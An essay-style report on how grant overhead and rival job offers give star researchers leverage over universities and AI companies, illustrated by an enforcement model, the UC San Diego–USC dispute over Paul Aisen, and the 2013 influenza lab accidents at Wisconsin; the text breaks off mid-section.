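# How grant overhead and competing job offers give star researchers power over their institutions, in universities and AI companies

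## How overhead and the power to leave create bargaining power

A star researcher is one whose departure would harm the employer far more than an ordinary colleague's, in money, prestige or competitive position. American universities have stars because a scientist who wins large government grants also brings in payments towards buildings, administration and services. AI companies have them because few people can do the work and rivals bid for those who can. In both places, a manager who wants to enforce a rule on a star has to consider that the star may leave.

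This matters especially for safety rules, because a university bears the loss when a star researcher leaves, while most of the harm from an escaped pathogen falls on people outside the university. It is reasonable to suspect that some employers will overlook safety violations to keep their stars. Only the record of individual cases can show whether they do, but we can estimate a university's financial incentive to do so, starting with how the US government pays for research.

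### How a grant is split

Much of American university science runs on grants from federal agencies, above all the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. The scientist who leads the laboratory and is responsible for the work is called the principal investigator, or PI. A grant covers the direct costs of a project, such as wages, chemicals and travel. It also covers indirect costs, which most researchers call overhead, for things that many laboratories share, such as buildings, electricity, accountants and lawyers. Their official US name is facilities and administrative costs, or F&A.

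The government pays overhead as a percentage of direct costs, and each university negotiates its own percentage, the indirect cost rate. At a rate of 50%, for example, every dollar of eligible direct costs brings the institution up to 50 cents more (Zhang 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*). Some universities have rates of 60% or higher, and none may use a rate below 15%.

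The overhead rate applies only to eligible costs, which the rules call modified total direct costs. These include wages and benefits, materials, services, travel and the first $50,000 of each subaward (a share of the grant that the university passes on to another institution), but not equipment or construction. If a laboratory spends $3.6 million on its projects in a year, including $400,000 for a microscope and $200,000 of a subaward above the $50,000 limit, its eligible base is $3 million. At a 55% rate, the university receives $1.65 million in overhead, which is 46% of the laboratory's direct spending and 31% of the total bill.

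Exclusions like these help explain why NIH pays less than the negotiated rates. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) found that negotiated rates at more than 350 institutions averaged 58%, but NIH paid an average of 42% in practice.

To obtain its rate, a university sends the government a proposal based on audited accounts of past spending. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), a consultants' study commissioned by two university associations, describes the procedure. The university sorts its shared costs into pools, such as building maintenance or departmental administration, and works out how much of each pool supports research rather than teaching or other activities. For buildings, it surveys who uses which rooms. The rate is the research share of the pools divided by the eligible direct costs of research. Government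 reviewers may ask for several rounds of documents and visit the campus to check the room survey, so reviewing a large university can take months. The agreed rate may then apply for years.

The university pays a grant's bills first and claims the money back afterward. Overhead comes in as the laboratory spends its direct costs, so the university receives it only while the research continues. Building costs take the longest to recover because the university usually finances construction itself and gets the research share back through depreciation, a fraction of the original cost each year. If a laboratory empties, that recovery falls until other funded research fills the rooms.

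### The safety office is part of the overhead

Attain Partners lists electricity, campus security, hazardous waste disposal and compliance with environmental health and safety rules among the shared costs. It also cites a 2000 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, attributed a substantial portion of universities' overhead to health, safety and other regulations. In 2025, the North Carolina news outlet The Assembly profiled a coronavirus laboratory at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and gave its biosafety measures as an example of what overhead covers. The university's overhead rate was 55%.

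Biosafety officers and institutional biosafety committees do most of the checking on hazardous biological work. A biosafety officer is an employee who oversees the safe handling of dangerous material by inspecting laboratories, advising PIs on containment, helping to plan for spills and reporting serious problems. An institutional biosafety committee reviews and approves research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning genetic material that scientists have recombined or made artificially. NIH requires a committee wherever it funds such research. The committee must have at least five members, two of them unaffiliated with the institution, and it decides what level of containment an experiment needs. At many institutions, it also reviews other hazardous biological work.

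The officer works for the university, and most of the committee's members are colleagues of the scientists whose plans they review. Overhead from the laboratories' grants helps pay for the office that oversees them. The money goes into a common pool, so no officer's salary depends on a single PI, but a university that lost several large laboratories would have less to spend on inspections.

The reimbursement rules also discourage spending on some kinds of compliance work. Since 1991, the administrative part of a university's overhead rate has been capped at 26% of the eligible base. According to Attain Partners, administrative costs already exceed the cap at more than 95% of universities with over $10 million a year in federal research funding. If one of these universities hires another compliance administrator whose salary counts as an administrative cost, it gets no extra reimbursement.

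### Who owns the grant

The PI writes the proposal, but the award legally belongs to the institution. The university accepts the money and its conditions, and answers to the sponsor if someone misuses the funds. A PI who resigns therefore has no right to take the grant along. The university can nominate another scientist to lead the project, let the award end, or relinquish it. To relinquish an NIH grant, the university signs a statement giving up its claim and estimating the unspent balance. The PI's new institution then applies to take over the remainder, and NIH decides whether to approve the transfer.

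When a PI moves, the grant usually follows. The sponsor chose the project partly because of who would run it, and the old university may have nobody with the same skills to take over. A university known for keeping departing scientists' grants would also find it harder to recruit. After the transfer, the new institution collects overhead at its own rate. The old institution still has some leverage because the transfer needs its consent, and universities do fight over such moves. In 2015, the University of California, San Diego sued the University of Southern California over an Alzheimer's research programme that was moving there.

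A researcher's threat to leave is more believable when they have a good outside option (the best alternative to their current job), such as a rival's offer. Even a PI with large grants has little to threaten with if they have no offers. If a PI does have one, the university may offer a retention package of pay, equipment, space or staff to persuade them to stay. Universities sometimes fund these packages from overhead receipts.

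### An illustrative model of enforcement

The model below is an illustration. Its figures are invented, and few administrators would ever write such a sum down.

Suppose a university learns that a star's laboratory is breaking a safety rule. Let *c* be the direct cost of enforcing the rule, such as staff time and legal fees. Let *p* be the added chance that the star leaves because of the enforcement, and let *L* be the exit loss: what the university loses if the star leaves, after subtracting the costs it no longer has to pay. On average, enforcement then costs the university

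*c* + *pL*.

If enforcement removes a chance *q* of an accident that would cost the university *H*, it saves the university *qH* on average. A university that considers only its own finances enforces the rule when *qH* is larger than *c* + *pL*.

In this example, *c* is zero. The laboratory has $3 million a year of eligible direct costs, and its grants have four years left. At a 55% rate, the university receives $1.65 million a year in overhead. If the laboratory left, the university would save $0.65 million a year on costs such as the laboratory's electricity and waste disposal. It would also have $2 million of stranded facilities, which are too specialised for anyone else there to use as they stand. To avoid counting the same building twice, that $2 million should include only losses, such as the expense of converting the rooms, that are not already counted in the lost overhead.

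| $ million | At a 55% rate | At a 15% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead received per year | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| Costs that would end with the laboratory, per year | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Net loss per year if it leaves | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Net loss over four years | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Stranded facilities | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Exit loss, *L* | 6.00 | 1.20 |
| Expected cost of enforcing, with *p* = 10% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
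| Loss the university expects to avoid | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Does it enforce? | No | Yes |

Enforcement would save the university an expected $0.2 million by removing a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 million in damages, clean-up and lost funding. At the 55% rate, enforcing would cost the university $0.6 million on average, so it doesn't enforce. If the same accident would cost the public $1 billion, removing that 1% chance would be worth $10 million to the public, nearly 17 times what enforcement would cost the university.

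The star in the example doesn't have to threaten to leave, because *p* is only the administrators' guess at how likely that is. At the 55% overhead rate, any guess above about 3.3% is enough to make the administrators hold back.

The public benefit may be smaller than $10 million, because a star who leaves may take the hazard to the next employer. If that employer is equally lax, a 10% chance of departure would reduce the benefit by $1 million, which doesn't change the conclusion. Most of what the university loses when a star leaves is not a loss to the public, because the grant and its overhead go to another university.

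At a 15% rate, the laboratory brings in less overhead than the running costs it causes. Only the stranded facilities make its departure expensive, so *L* falls to $1.2 million and the university enforces. With the other figures unchanged, the university switches to enforcing when the rate falls below about 22%. This does not show that low overhead makes laboratories safer, because the margin in favour of enforcing at 15% is only $80,000 and *c* is never zero in practice. An investigation, some retraining and a few months of extra inspections could use up that margin, and the university would have less money to pay for them.

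The exit loss also depends on the sponsor. Graddy-Reed, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *The distribution of indirect cost recovery in academic research*, report that non-federal funders pay less towards overhead. If the laboratory in the example drew its $3 million from a foundation that paid 10%, the exit loss would be $0.6 million. Two PIs with equal budgets and reputations can therefore have quite different bargaining power over the same university.

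Real decisions could go the other way for several reasons. A PI may accept correction without considering leaving, in which case *p* is close to zero. Lenience towards one star encourages others to expect the same. NIH can suspend an institution's funding for breaches of its biosafety rules, and the suspension can extend beyond the offending laboratory, so *H* may be much larger than the cost of an accident. The model also treats the university as a single decision-maker, but a dean may lose a star's overhead immediately and never have to pay for an accident.

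In an AI company, the exit loss consists of delayed products, weaker standing with investors and the departure of colleagues who follow the star, rather than lost overhead. The value of *p* depends heavily on what rivals will pay. The same inequality applies, but outsiders have much less information for estimating its terms.

### Is overhead profit?

Universities deny that they gain from overhead. It reimburses costs they have documented, and they say it reimburses too little. According to Attain Partners, universities failed to recover $6.8 billion of their indirect costs in the 2023 financial year, not counting administrative costs above the 26% ceiling. The same study cites a 1996 comparison by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, in which indirect costs made up 31% of total research costs at universities, 33% at federal laboratories and 36% at companies. University of California authors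 argued in The Scientist in 2026 that universities have to subsidise more and more of their federal research from other funds.

These are interested parties, and there is evidence that costs were at times higher than necessary. Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* (2026) notes that past audits found inflated overhead and personal perks. It also describes research by the accounting scholar Anthony Le and coauthors on rules introduced in 1996, which made universities classify direct and indirect costs consistently and limited what they could claim. Research costs fell afterwards, with no observable change in the number of publications or patents. Le attributes most of the saving to NIH using the clearer accounts to turn down applicants who were more likely to spend money on things other than research. These findings don't show that universities make a profit on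 grants, and the ceilings and exclusions that hold reimbursement down are a matter of public record.

The model holds even if universities are right that overhead doesn't cover the full cost of supporting research. Suppose that supporting the laboratory in the example costs $2 million a year. The university recovers $1.65 million of this in overhead, so it loses $350,000 a year by hosting the star. If the star leaves, the university saves only the $650,000 of costs that end with the laboratory. It still has to pay the other $1.35 million, for loan payments on the building, the accounts office and the security staff, with no overhead from the laboratory to help cover it. Its yearly loss rises from $350,000 to $1.35 million, which leaves it $1 million a year worse off, as in the table.

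Economists advise ignoring sunk costs because no decision can recover money already spent. A university that follows this advice still has reason to worry about a star researcher leaving, because it would lose the future repayment it expected.

Attain Partners' own figures suggest that many of these costs are fixed. Actual administrative costs averaged about 40% of the eligible base among universities that reported $100 million or less in research spending, and about 32% among those that reported $400 million or more. The study attributes this difference to large institutions spreading fixed costs over more research. A comparison between universities cannot show what one laboratory adds or saves, but it is consistent with the view that when a laboratory leaves, the university must still pay much of that laboratory's share of the costs.

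How long a university's loss lasts after a researcher leaves depends on the laboratory space. A new researcher with new grants may take over an ordinary laboratory within a year or two, and over a longer period the university can shrink its central offices. But rooms built for work with dangerous pathogens suit few other scientists, so the loss is likely to be greatest in some of the laboratories where a lapse would do the most harm.

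### The 15% cap

On 7 February 2025, NIH announced that it would cap its overhead rate at 15% for new and existing grants, starting three days later. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense followed with their own caps. The NIH plan nearly tested how much universities depend on overhead.

NIH estimated that a flat 15% overhead rate would save more than $4 billion a year. *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a policy brief that Azoulay and colleagues adapted from their paper for the think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that most institutions would lose 15–20% of their NIH funding. As a rough check, a university receives $142 for every $100 of direct costs at the average effective rate of 42%, and would receive $115 at 15%, which is 19% less. Azoulay and colleagues found that the institutions most closely linked to commercial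 patents and drug development would lose disproportionately.

State attorneys general, university associations and medical groups sued immediately. A federal court in Massachusetts suspended the cap, then blocked it permanently in April 2025. Courts also stopped the other agencies' caps, so negotiated rates did not change in 2025.

On 5 January 2026 the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the judgment against NIH. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that represented some of the plaintiffs, the court held that the 15% cap violated a clause in NIH's budget. Congress had added the clause after an earlier attempt at a uniform cap in 2017, and it bars the agency from departing from the system of negotiated rates. The cap also broke the government's own regulations, which allow an agency to deviate from a negotiated rate for a single award or a class of awards, but not for every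 award at once, as NIH had done. The regulations also require an agency to announce such a change first and carry it out as a separate step. NIH had argued that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money under individual grants. The judges disagreed because the plaintiffs were challenging a general policy.

The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court within the 90 days allowed, and gave no public reason, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations. The administration also dropped its appeals over the other three caps. In August 2026 a judge ordered it to pay more than $450,000 towards the Association of American Universities' legal fees in the Defense Department case (Thomas and Scarcella, *US must pay university group's legal fees*,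 2026).

The episode is good evidence for the part of the model that says institutions depend on overhead, because those that stood to lose a sixth or more of their NIH money sued their largest sponsor within days. It gives no evidence on whether that dependence makes them lenient with individual PIs. The universities were defending all their overhead rather than one star's share of it, and since rates never fell, nobody could observe whether universities with less at stake enforce their rules more readily.

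The administration is still seeking lower overhead. It requested the 15% cap again in its 2027 budget, but Senate Appropriations Committee chair Susan Collins rejected the idea, according to Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a general rewrite of the rules for federal grants. The proposal would not change negotiated rates, but Zhang explains that it would direct agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates when all else is equal, and would disallow some costs that certain agencies now accept as overhead, such as journal subscriptions. It would also give political appointees more say over awards and make it easier to cancel grants already under way. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 comments, most of them hostile, according to Sweet's *University opposes changes to federal-grant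 guidelines* (2026).

Congress has temporarily held off both efforts with a stopgap funding law, which President Trump signed on 2 September 2026. The law extends the ban on changing overhead rates and blocks the OMB rule until 11 December, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The rule's opponents want Congress to extend the block. Their appeal, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, said that none of the proposed funding bills for 2027 would block the rule. The negotiated rates look safer. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by an association of public universities, shows that House committee bills for 2027 would keep them for the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Departments of Commerce and Energy.

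In July 2025, university and research associations completed a proposed replacement, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. It would itemise overhead costs for each project instead of using a single rate for each institution, so sponsors could see what they were paying for. The associations want Congress to adopt it across the government with a two-year transition. So far, Congress has told agencies to discuss FAIR but forbidden them to implement it. OMB objects that the model may increase payments to large organisations and would leave the system complex.

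FAIR would make it easier to see what a university loses when a researcher leaves, because the university would have a list of the shared costs that each project helps to cover. It would probably do little to reduce those losses. If a project moved to another university, its itemised payments would move with it, and the original university would still have to pay for the building.

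## UC San Diego against USC: what a university loses when a laboratory moves

In June 2015 the Alzheimer's researcher Paul Aisen left the University of California, San Diego for the University of Southern California (USC), a private university in Los Angeles, and tried to take a national research programme with him. The University of California (UC) sued. The four-year case made job offers, budgets and private emails public, so it shows in unusual detail what a university can lose when a star researcher leaves.

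The two sides settled before trial, so no jury decided whose account was true. Much of what is known about the planning of the move is UC's version of events, from its amended complaint of January 2019, which appears alongside University of California and USC's *Settlement Agreement* (2019).

### The offer

The programme, called the Alzheimer's Disease Cooperative Study, tested new treatments at about 70 medical centres and clinics in the United States and Canada. UC San Diego had run it since 1991 under an agreement with the National Institute on Aging, which is part of NIH. About 80 employees in rented offices next to the campus coordinated the trials and managed the data that the other centres sent in. Aisen had been the director since 2007.

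Aisen complained that red tape and money troubles at UC San Diego were holding his research back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal fight between USC, UCSD could have implications for Alzheimer's research* (2015). He and USC said in court claims reported by Courthouse News that he had asked UC San Diego for more support with little success, and that the programme's steering committee had backed his decision to look for another institution to host it. USC's lawyers also accused UC San Diego of pressing him to move the offices onto campus so that it could collect overhead of up to 55% (San Diego Reader's *UCSD's ethics conundrum continues as backstage deals loom*).

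According to UC's complaint, Aisen approached USC in November 2014. He and two colleagues then wrote a business plan for the move, which projected that the programme would bring in $343 million from about twenty funders over the next five years. UC said that more than $100 million in funding was already under contract.

In May 2015 USC offered Aisen $500,000 a year, a raise of $110,000, plus a home loan and other benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USC's dean drug scandal could take a costly toll* (2017). UC's original complaint, as described by Courthouse News, said that the salary ran through 2020 on condition that he obtained outside research funding, and that USC would lend up to $8 million to set up a new institute for him in San Diego. The 2019 complaint alleges that research funds were to cover both his raise and his staff's signing bonuses. If so, the grants he brought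 would have covered much of the cost of hiring him.

UC San Diego tried to keep him. It heard in March 2015 that he might leave, and it formed a retention committee that met with him many times.

### Who controlled the data

On 22 May 2015 Aisen told his staff that the programme was moving to USC. UC San Diego suspended his access to its computers the same day because it feared he would take the trial data. The two sides disagree about why he got it back a few days later. UC says it restored his email and let him stay on as director because he implied he had not yet decided to leave. Aisen and USC say that an official first demanded he sign a loyalty oath, and that NIH intervened to restore his access. UC San Diego replied that the so-called oath only reaffirmed what he had already agreed to as an employee (Xconomy's *USC Countersues UCSD as Fight Over Alzheimer's Study Intensifies* (2015)).

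UC alleges that Aisen and two computing managers moved the live trial database from a campus computer centre to an Amazon cloud account that weekend, and put the account in Aisen's name in early June. He resigned later that month, and about 30 staff were to follow him. USC gave the two managers, who had the passwords, signing bonuses of $10,000 each and, by UC's figures, raised their pay by about 35% and 25%. A UC San Diego dean told KPBS that the university could see the database but not operate it, like the owner of a stolen car who may look at it but not drive it (*Legal Battle Highlights USC's Plans To Expand Into San Diego Science*).

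UC sued on 2 July. USC's lawyer argued in court that the people left at UC San Diego were "not competent to run it". The judge disagreed, and on 4 August she ordered USC and Aisen to return control of the data and systems. However, her order left the trials' sponsors free to assign their own rights in the data to USC.

### The sponsors followed the researcher

The drug company Eli Lilly was paying for much of the programme's main trial, A4, which tested whether a drug could slow Alzheimer's in people who did not yet have memory problems. UC's president, Janet Napolitano, personally lobbied the head of the company to leave its money at UC. In early August 2015 the company announced it would end UC San Diego's management of the trial, saying this was best for the study and its participants (Eli Lilly's *Lilly to End Contract with the University of California, San Diego*).

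By the end of that month, USC said it had won eight of the programme's ten main contracts, worth up to $93.5 million. UC San Diego confirmed the setback but said the figure might be too high (Los Angeles Times, *USC siphoning off much of Alzheimer's project funding from UC San Diego*, 2015). A federal judge later wrote that five of the six major sponsors appeared to have switched early on (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Contempt Sanctions*, 2016).

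UC San Diego legally owned the main NIH grant, worth about $11 million a year, so it kept the grant and nominated new principal investigators. NIH approved them on 16 July, less than a month after Aisen resigned, according to UC San Diego.

Ownership protected UC San Diego much less where a company was paying, because a company that preferred Aisen could end its contract and sign a new one with USC. In an email quoted in UC's complaint, one of Aisen's colleagues told Toyama Chemical, a Japanese sponsor, that he believed it could cancel with 30 days' notice. Toyama insisted on consulting UC San Diego and kept its trial there, but most of the other companies left. According to a project director's message in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Lilly ends Alzheimer's study contract with UCSD as California judge steps in* (2015), each centre in the A4 trial had separate contracts with NIH and Eli Lilly, so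 the company's share of the trial could move while the federal share stayed.

The protection for federal money is also temporary, because a university that keeps a star's current grant cannot stop the star from winning another. Aisen later led a new NIH-funded trial from his institute at USC, according to the Keck School of Medicine of USC.

In 2015 Richard Seligman, a grants administrator at the California Institute of Technology with more than four decades of experience, told the Los Angeles Times that researchers commonly change universities and get permission to take their grants along. He said the old university sometimes keeps part of a large grant for colleagues who stay. He had never heard of a lawsuit like this one. This is one person's impression, not a count of transfers, but it suggests that UC San Diego was unusual in going to court over the money.

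### From the lawsuit to the settlement

USC and Aisen countersued in July 2015, accusing UC of defaming Aisen, demanding an illegal loyalty oath and endangering patients by cutting off the computer access he used to adjust their doses of experimental drugs. They also moved the case to federal court, where Judge Roger Benitez let the central claims on both sides go forward. He allowed UC to pursue Aisen for breaching his duties as director, and both Aisen and USC for using UC's computers without permission, but dismissed UC's claim over the taking of the data (Courthouse News).

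UC also asked Benitez to hold USC and Aisen in contempt for keeping control of the database. He refused in September 2016 because UC had not proved that they broke a specific instruction, and they might have been holding data legitimately for the sponsors that had moved. UC repeated the accusation in its 2019 complaint, after the case had returned to state court. By then the order had been in force for more than three years, and UC said it had already suffered much of the harm the order was meant to prevent.

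UC wanted $185 million in damages, plus a punitive award that could have been several times as large. On 1 July 2019 it settled for $50 million and a public apology. USC and Aisen said they regretted the disruption caused by the way he and his staff had left, and USC said these actions fell short of its standards of ethics and integrity. The agreement also cancelled the order to return the database, gave USC the Amazon account and let it keep using the data system for its research. Aisen's team and most of the sponsors also stayed at USC.

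### Did USC recruit for the grant money?

Aisen was one of many such hires. USC's president, C. L. Max Nikias, wanted to raise the university's reputation quickly by recruiting what it called "transformative faculty", well-known professors who often brought large grants. Carmen Puliafito, the medical school's dean, led the effort there and recruited more than 70 academics in eight years from UC campuses, Stanford, Harvard and other universities. USC could afford this because it had an endowment of $4.5 billion, compared with UC San Diego's $752 million, although UC San Diego received more than twice as much NIH funding as USC.

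In 2013 Puliafito had hired two brain researchers, Arthur Toga and Paul Thompson, from UC's Los Angeles campus, UCLA. UC complained to government regulators that USC was choosing researchers for their grant funding and, while they still worked for UC, secretly planning with them to move the grants. USC paid UCLA more than $2 million in a confidential settlement. The settlement evidently did not deter USC, because Puliafito began pursuing Aisen in late 2014. In April 2015 he emailed USC's provost that he would "quarterback the process".

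USC denied recruiting Aisen for his grant money. Puliafito testified in 2016 that he would have given Aisen a post even if the grants had stayed in San Diego, calling that "the risk we were willing to take." His testimony is weak evidence, because he also said in it that he had stepped down as dean to take a job at a biotechnology company, and the company did not offer him that job until more than a month after he resigned. USC later acknowledged that he had quit during a confrontation with the provost over his behaviour and performance.

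If UC described the written terms correctly, USC made Aisen's salary depend on outside funding and discussed a plan to move the whole programme, so it must have cared about the grants, though perhaps mainly for prestige rather than overhead. Other universities recruited this way too. Times Higher Education's *USC to pay San Diego $50 million for poaching scientist* described a national practice in which wealthier universities hire established stars to improve their reputations. UC San Diego's chancellor, Pradeep Khosla, said that his own campus also recruited from others, but he objected to "raiding", by which he meant stripping another university of a whole area of research.

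### How large was the loss?

None of the sums in the case measures UC San Diego's loss from the programme's departure. The $343 million was the programme's projected total income, most of which would have been spent on running the trials. If all direct spending had carried 55% overhead, the university would have received about $122 million in overhead over the five years. The real figure was probably far lower, because the programme passed money on to dozens of other centres in subawards, which earn little overhead. The programme also rented its offices, so its departure would not have left the university with an expensive empty building.

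The settlement isn't a good measure of the loss either, because USC was also paying to avoid a trial and a possible punitive award. UC San Diego also lost things that are hard to price. The programme's staff and data system had taken more than two decades to build, and within a year or so the programme had lost A4, a large brain-imaging study and other trials (Alzforum's *Howard Feldman to Breathe New Life Into ADCS*). The university had to recruit a new director, and UC's central office put $4 million into a related programme of early trials, LaFee wrote in the university's announcement.

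Still, the case supports the model's account of the threat to leave. A star with loyal sponsors and a rival university willing to hire them could move most of a large programme's main contracts within about ten weeks of resigning, even though the original university owned the grants, sued and won an early court order. An administrator who saw this would have good reason to take the next such threat seriously.

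### Safety in the dispute

UC San Diego was not enforcing a safety rule when Aisen decided to leave, so we cannot tell from this case whether fear of losing him would have weakened enforcement. The university raised safety only after the dispute began. UC alleged that moving the database broke the trials' protocols, which an independent ethics committee had approved and which required the data to stay in the campus computer centre. It also said that shutting down the system for the move put participants at unnecessary risk.

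The suspension of Aisen's computer access is the closest this case comes to a test of whether a university will relax its control over a star it hopes to keep. The official responsible for protecting research participants had agreed to the suspension. By UC's own account, the university lifted it within days because it thought Aisen might stay, and he was still the director when the database account passed into his name. But if Aisen and USC are right that NIH stepped in, the university may have had little choice about lifting it.

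NIH has since made it harder to use a transfer to escape an investigation. According to the University of Utah's *NIH Transfer Process*, it expects both universities to disclose whether a move is related to safety or work environment concerns involving the principal investigator. The examples given are harassment, bullying and retaliation rather than laboratory hazards. Granted AI (2026), a commercial grants site, reports that under a 2026 notice NIH may also refuse to transfer a grant while misconduct concerns are unresolved. Such a refusal would make a researcher under investigation less attractive to a rival and weaken any threat to leave, though it would not have stopped Eli Lilly from moving its contract.

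## The University of Wisconsin–Madison and its influenza laboratory

Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is one of the world's leading influenza researchers. When a rival tried to hire him, Wisconsin more than tripled his salary to keep him. His laboratory works with dangerous flu viruses and had two accidents in 2013 and an equipment failure in 2019. Safety played little part in the fight over Paul Aisen's move to USC, but at Wisconsin, letters and incident reports show how safety staff dealt with a star researcher in whom the university had invested heavily.

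### What Wisconsin spent on Kawaoka

Kawaoka joined the School of Veterinary Medicine in 1997. In 2006 the university announced a $9 million institute to house his research programme, with 20,000 square feet in its research park and room for up to 28 people. The university shared the cost with the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, a private foundation that supports the university's research. Kawaoka then had about $7 million in grants and contracts spread over several years, according to UW–Madison's *UW-Madison to launch new influenza research institute*. He became head of the institute and managed several faculty positions and laboratories (The Daily Cardinal's *UW a focus in avian flu controversy* (2011)).

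The plans included rooms at the second-highest level of containment. The campus had no such rooms, so Kawaoka was sending some projects to a laboratory in Canada, including one on a replica of the 1918 pandemic virus. *Courting Cash-Tajima-ushi Risks Deadly Return to 1918* (2007), a post on a blog that opposes the university's animal research, quotes these details from an alumni magazine article. The post gives a later estimate of $11.4 million for the new laboratory and argues that the university wanted to keep Kawaoka because of the money he brought in.

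The blog's figures allow a rough check of that argument. It lists four NIH awards to Kawaoka in 2006, worth about $1.66 million in total, and says that 48% of this went into the university's general fund. The 48% looks like an overhead rate rather than a share of the whole award. If the awards already included overhead at that rate, the university received at most about $540,000 of it that year. If they covered only direct costs, it received at most about $800,000 in addition to the awards. The $9 million institute therefore cost as much as 11 to 17 years of overhead at these amounts, and the university also had to pay the laboratory's running costs.

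University officials said that funding for influenza research was growing rapidly and that the institute would help them attract more grants and other leading researchers, so the overhead Kawaoka was already bringing in can't have been the whole reason for the investment. In November 2009, the Gates Foundation gave the university $9.5 million over five years for a project led by Kawaoka on early warning signs of pandemic viruses (AVMA's *Millions awarded for disease prevention research*). However, foundations usually pay less overhead than NIH, and the project involved an international team.

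The institute probably changed Kawaoka's bargaining power in two opposite ways. It gave the university more to lose if he left, because few other scientists could make full use of the high-containment rooms. But it may also have made him less likely to leave, because he could take this work only to an employer that had similar rooms or was willing to build them.

UW–Madison's *Virologist highest-paid prof*, a short notice in the university's press digest, reports that the university fought off a rival's attempt to lure Kawaoka away, and that the raise made him its highest-paid professor. The notice is undated and omits the rival's name, its offer and his new salary. Administrators who had just fought off a rival would have had a fresh reason to worry about upsetting him, but without a date we can't tell whether those who handled the 2013 accidents were in that position.

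### Counter-offers across the university

Wisconsin makes counter-offers to many of its faculty. It spent $23.6 million on retention in the 2015–16 academic year, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Report Shows UW-Madison Spent $23.6M On Retention Efforts In 2015-16*. It made 232 attempts to keep faculty, 144 of them in response to recruitment by other universities. Of those 144 people, 111 stayed, 29 accepted outside offers and four had not yet decided. The Associated Press (2016) reported that 34 professors left for other universities that year, a higher figure that may include people outside the 144 cases.

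Only $1.86 million of the retention money went on raises, although these have to be paid again every year. The other $21.7 million was one-time funding for needs such as equipment, research assistants and remodelled laboratories. The provost, Sarah Mangelsdorf, said this one-time funding came from the alumni research foundation, private gifts and overhead on federal grants. UW–Madison's *UW-Madison countered more outside job offers to faculty last year* attributes most of the retention spending to the foundation and federal overhead, but does not give the amount from each. At least some of the overhead that researchers brought in was therefore spent on keeping researchers whom rivals wanted.

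The year was unusual because the state had cut $250 million from higher education and weakened the legal protection of tenure, which encouraged other universities to recruit in Madison. But they had been recruiting there long before. In 2003–04, 98 Madison faculty received outside offers, and the university kept 56 of them with counter-offers, according to a budget paper from the Wisconsin Legislature. When the University of Pennsylvania tried to recruit the biochemist Laura Kiessling and her husband, it more or less asked them to name what they wanted, Kiessling said in UW–Madison's *Fighting to retain UW faculty*.

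These figures show that administrators took departures seriously and often paid to prevent them, but not that anyone relaxed a safety rule to keep a researcher. A university that can counter a rival's offer with money and laboratory space also has less need to offer leniency, especially since it could lose its federal funding by being lenient with a laboratory that handles pathogens.

### Two accidents in one week

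In 2011 Kawaoka and the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier drew worldwide criticism for separately modifying the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Leading flu scientists agreed to pause such work in 2012 and ended the pause early in 2013. That spring, before the accidents in November, the university tried to reassure the public about its precautions. Rebecca Moritz of its biosafety office explained that the laboratory used only flu viruses sensitive to antiviral drugs (Medical Xpress (2013)).

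On 9 November a researcher was carrying three stacked culture plates to an incubator when he dropped one. About 8 millilitres of fluid containing H5N1 spilled on the floor, and some splashed his protective suit below the knee. Two or three inches of skin were bare between the suit and his shoe covers, but the university later said no fluid had landed there. He disinfected himself and the room and called the scientist on duty.

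The scientist on duty contacted the university's alternate responsible official, a deputy to the employee responsible to the federal government for work with dangerous pathogens. She consulted an infectious disease doctor, who thought the researcher didn't need antiviral drugs. She insisted on a prescription for Tamiflu anyway, and the doctor agreed. The researcher then went home without quarantine. This account comes from letters and incident reports that Lynn Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gave to The Intercept, collected in its *UW Madison Lab Accident Reports to NIH* (2022).

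A week later, a researcher in the same laboratory pricked his finger with a needle while drawing up fluid that contained a hybrid flu virus. One of the virus's genes came from H5N1 and the rest from the 2009 pandemic strain. The university's rules allowed needles only for anaesthetising animals, drawing their blood or injecting eggs. He washed the wound for 15 minutes and took his first dose of Tamiflu about two hours after the accident. He had been prescribed the lower, preventive dose, but both the laboratory manager and the state's chief medical officer wanted him to take the higher treatment dose.

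The manager drove him home in a mask to quarantine for a week, and the university moved his family to a hotel and then to a campus apartment. Staff notified the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that evening and NIH the next morning. His early tests were negative, and neither he nor the researcher involved in the spill had reported any illness when NIH reviewed the accidents a month later.

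Both accidents carried a low risk of infection because flu usually spreads through the airways. The university said that neither virus was known to spread between mammals. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a critic of such research, objected that a strain partway towards spreading between mammals could still be a serious concern (The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols*). Kawaoka replied that the mutation in question came from a human patient and that his team had not tested whether the virus could spread.

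### NIH threatens the grant

When NIH reviewed the needle prick, Wisconsin officials said they would quarantine every exposed researcher at home, whatever the risk. NIH's guidelines allow home quarantine after a low-risk exposure to H5N1, but if a researcher may have inhaled a strain that spreads between mammals, the university must isolate them somewhere else.

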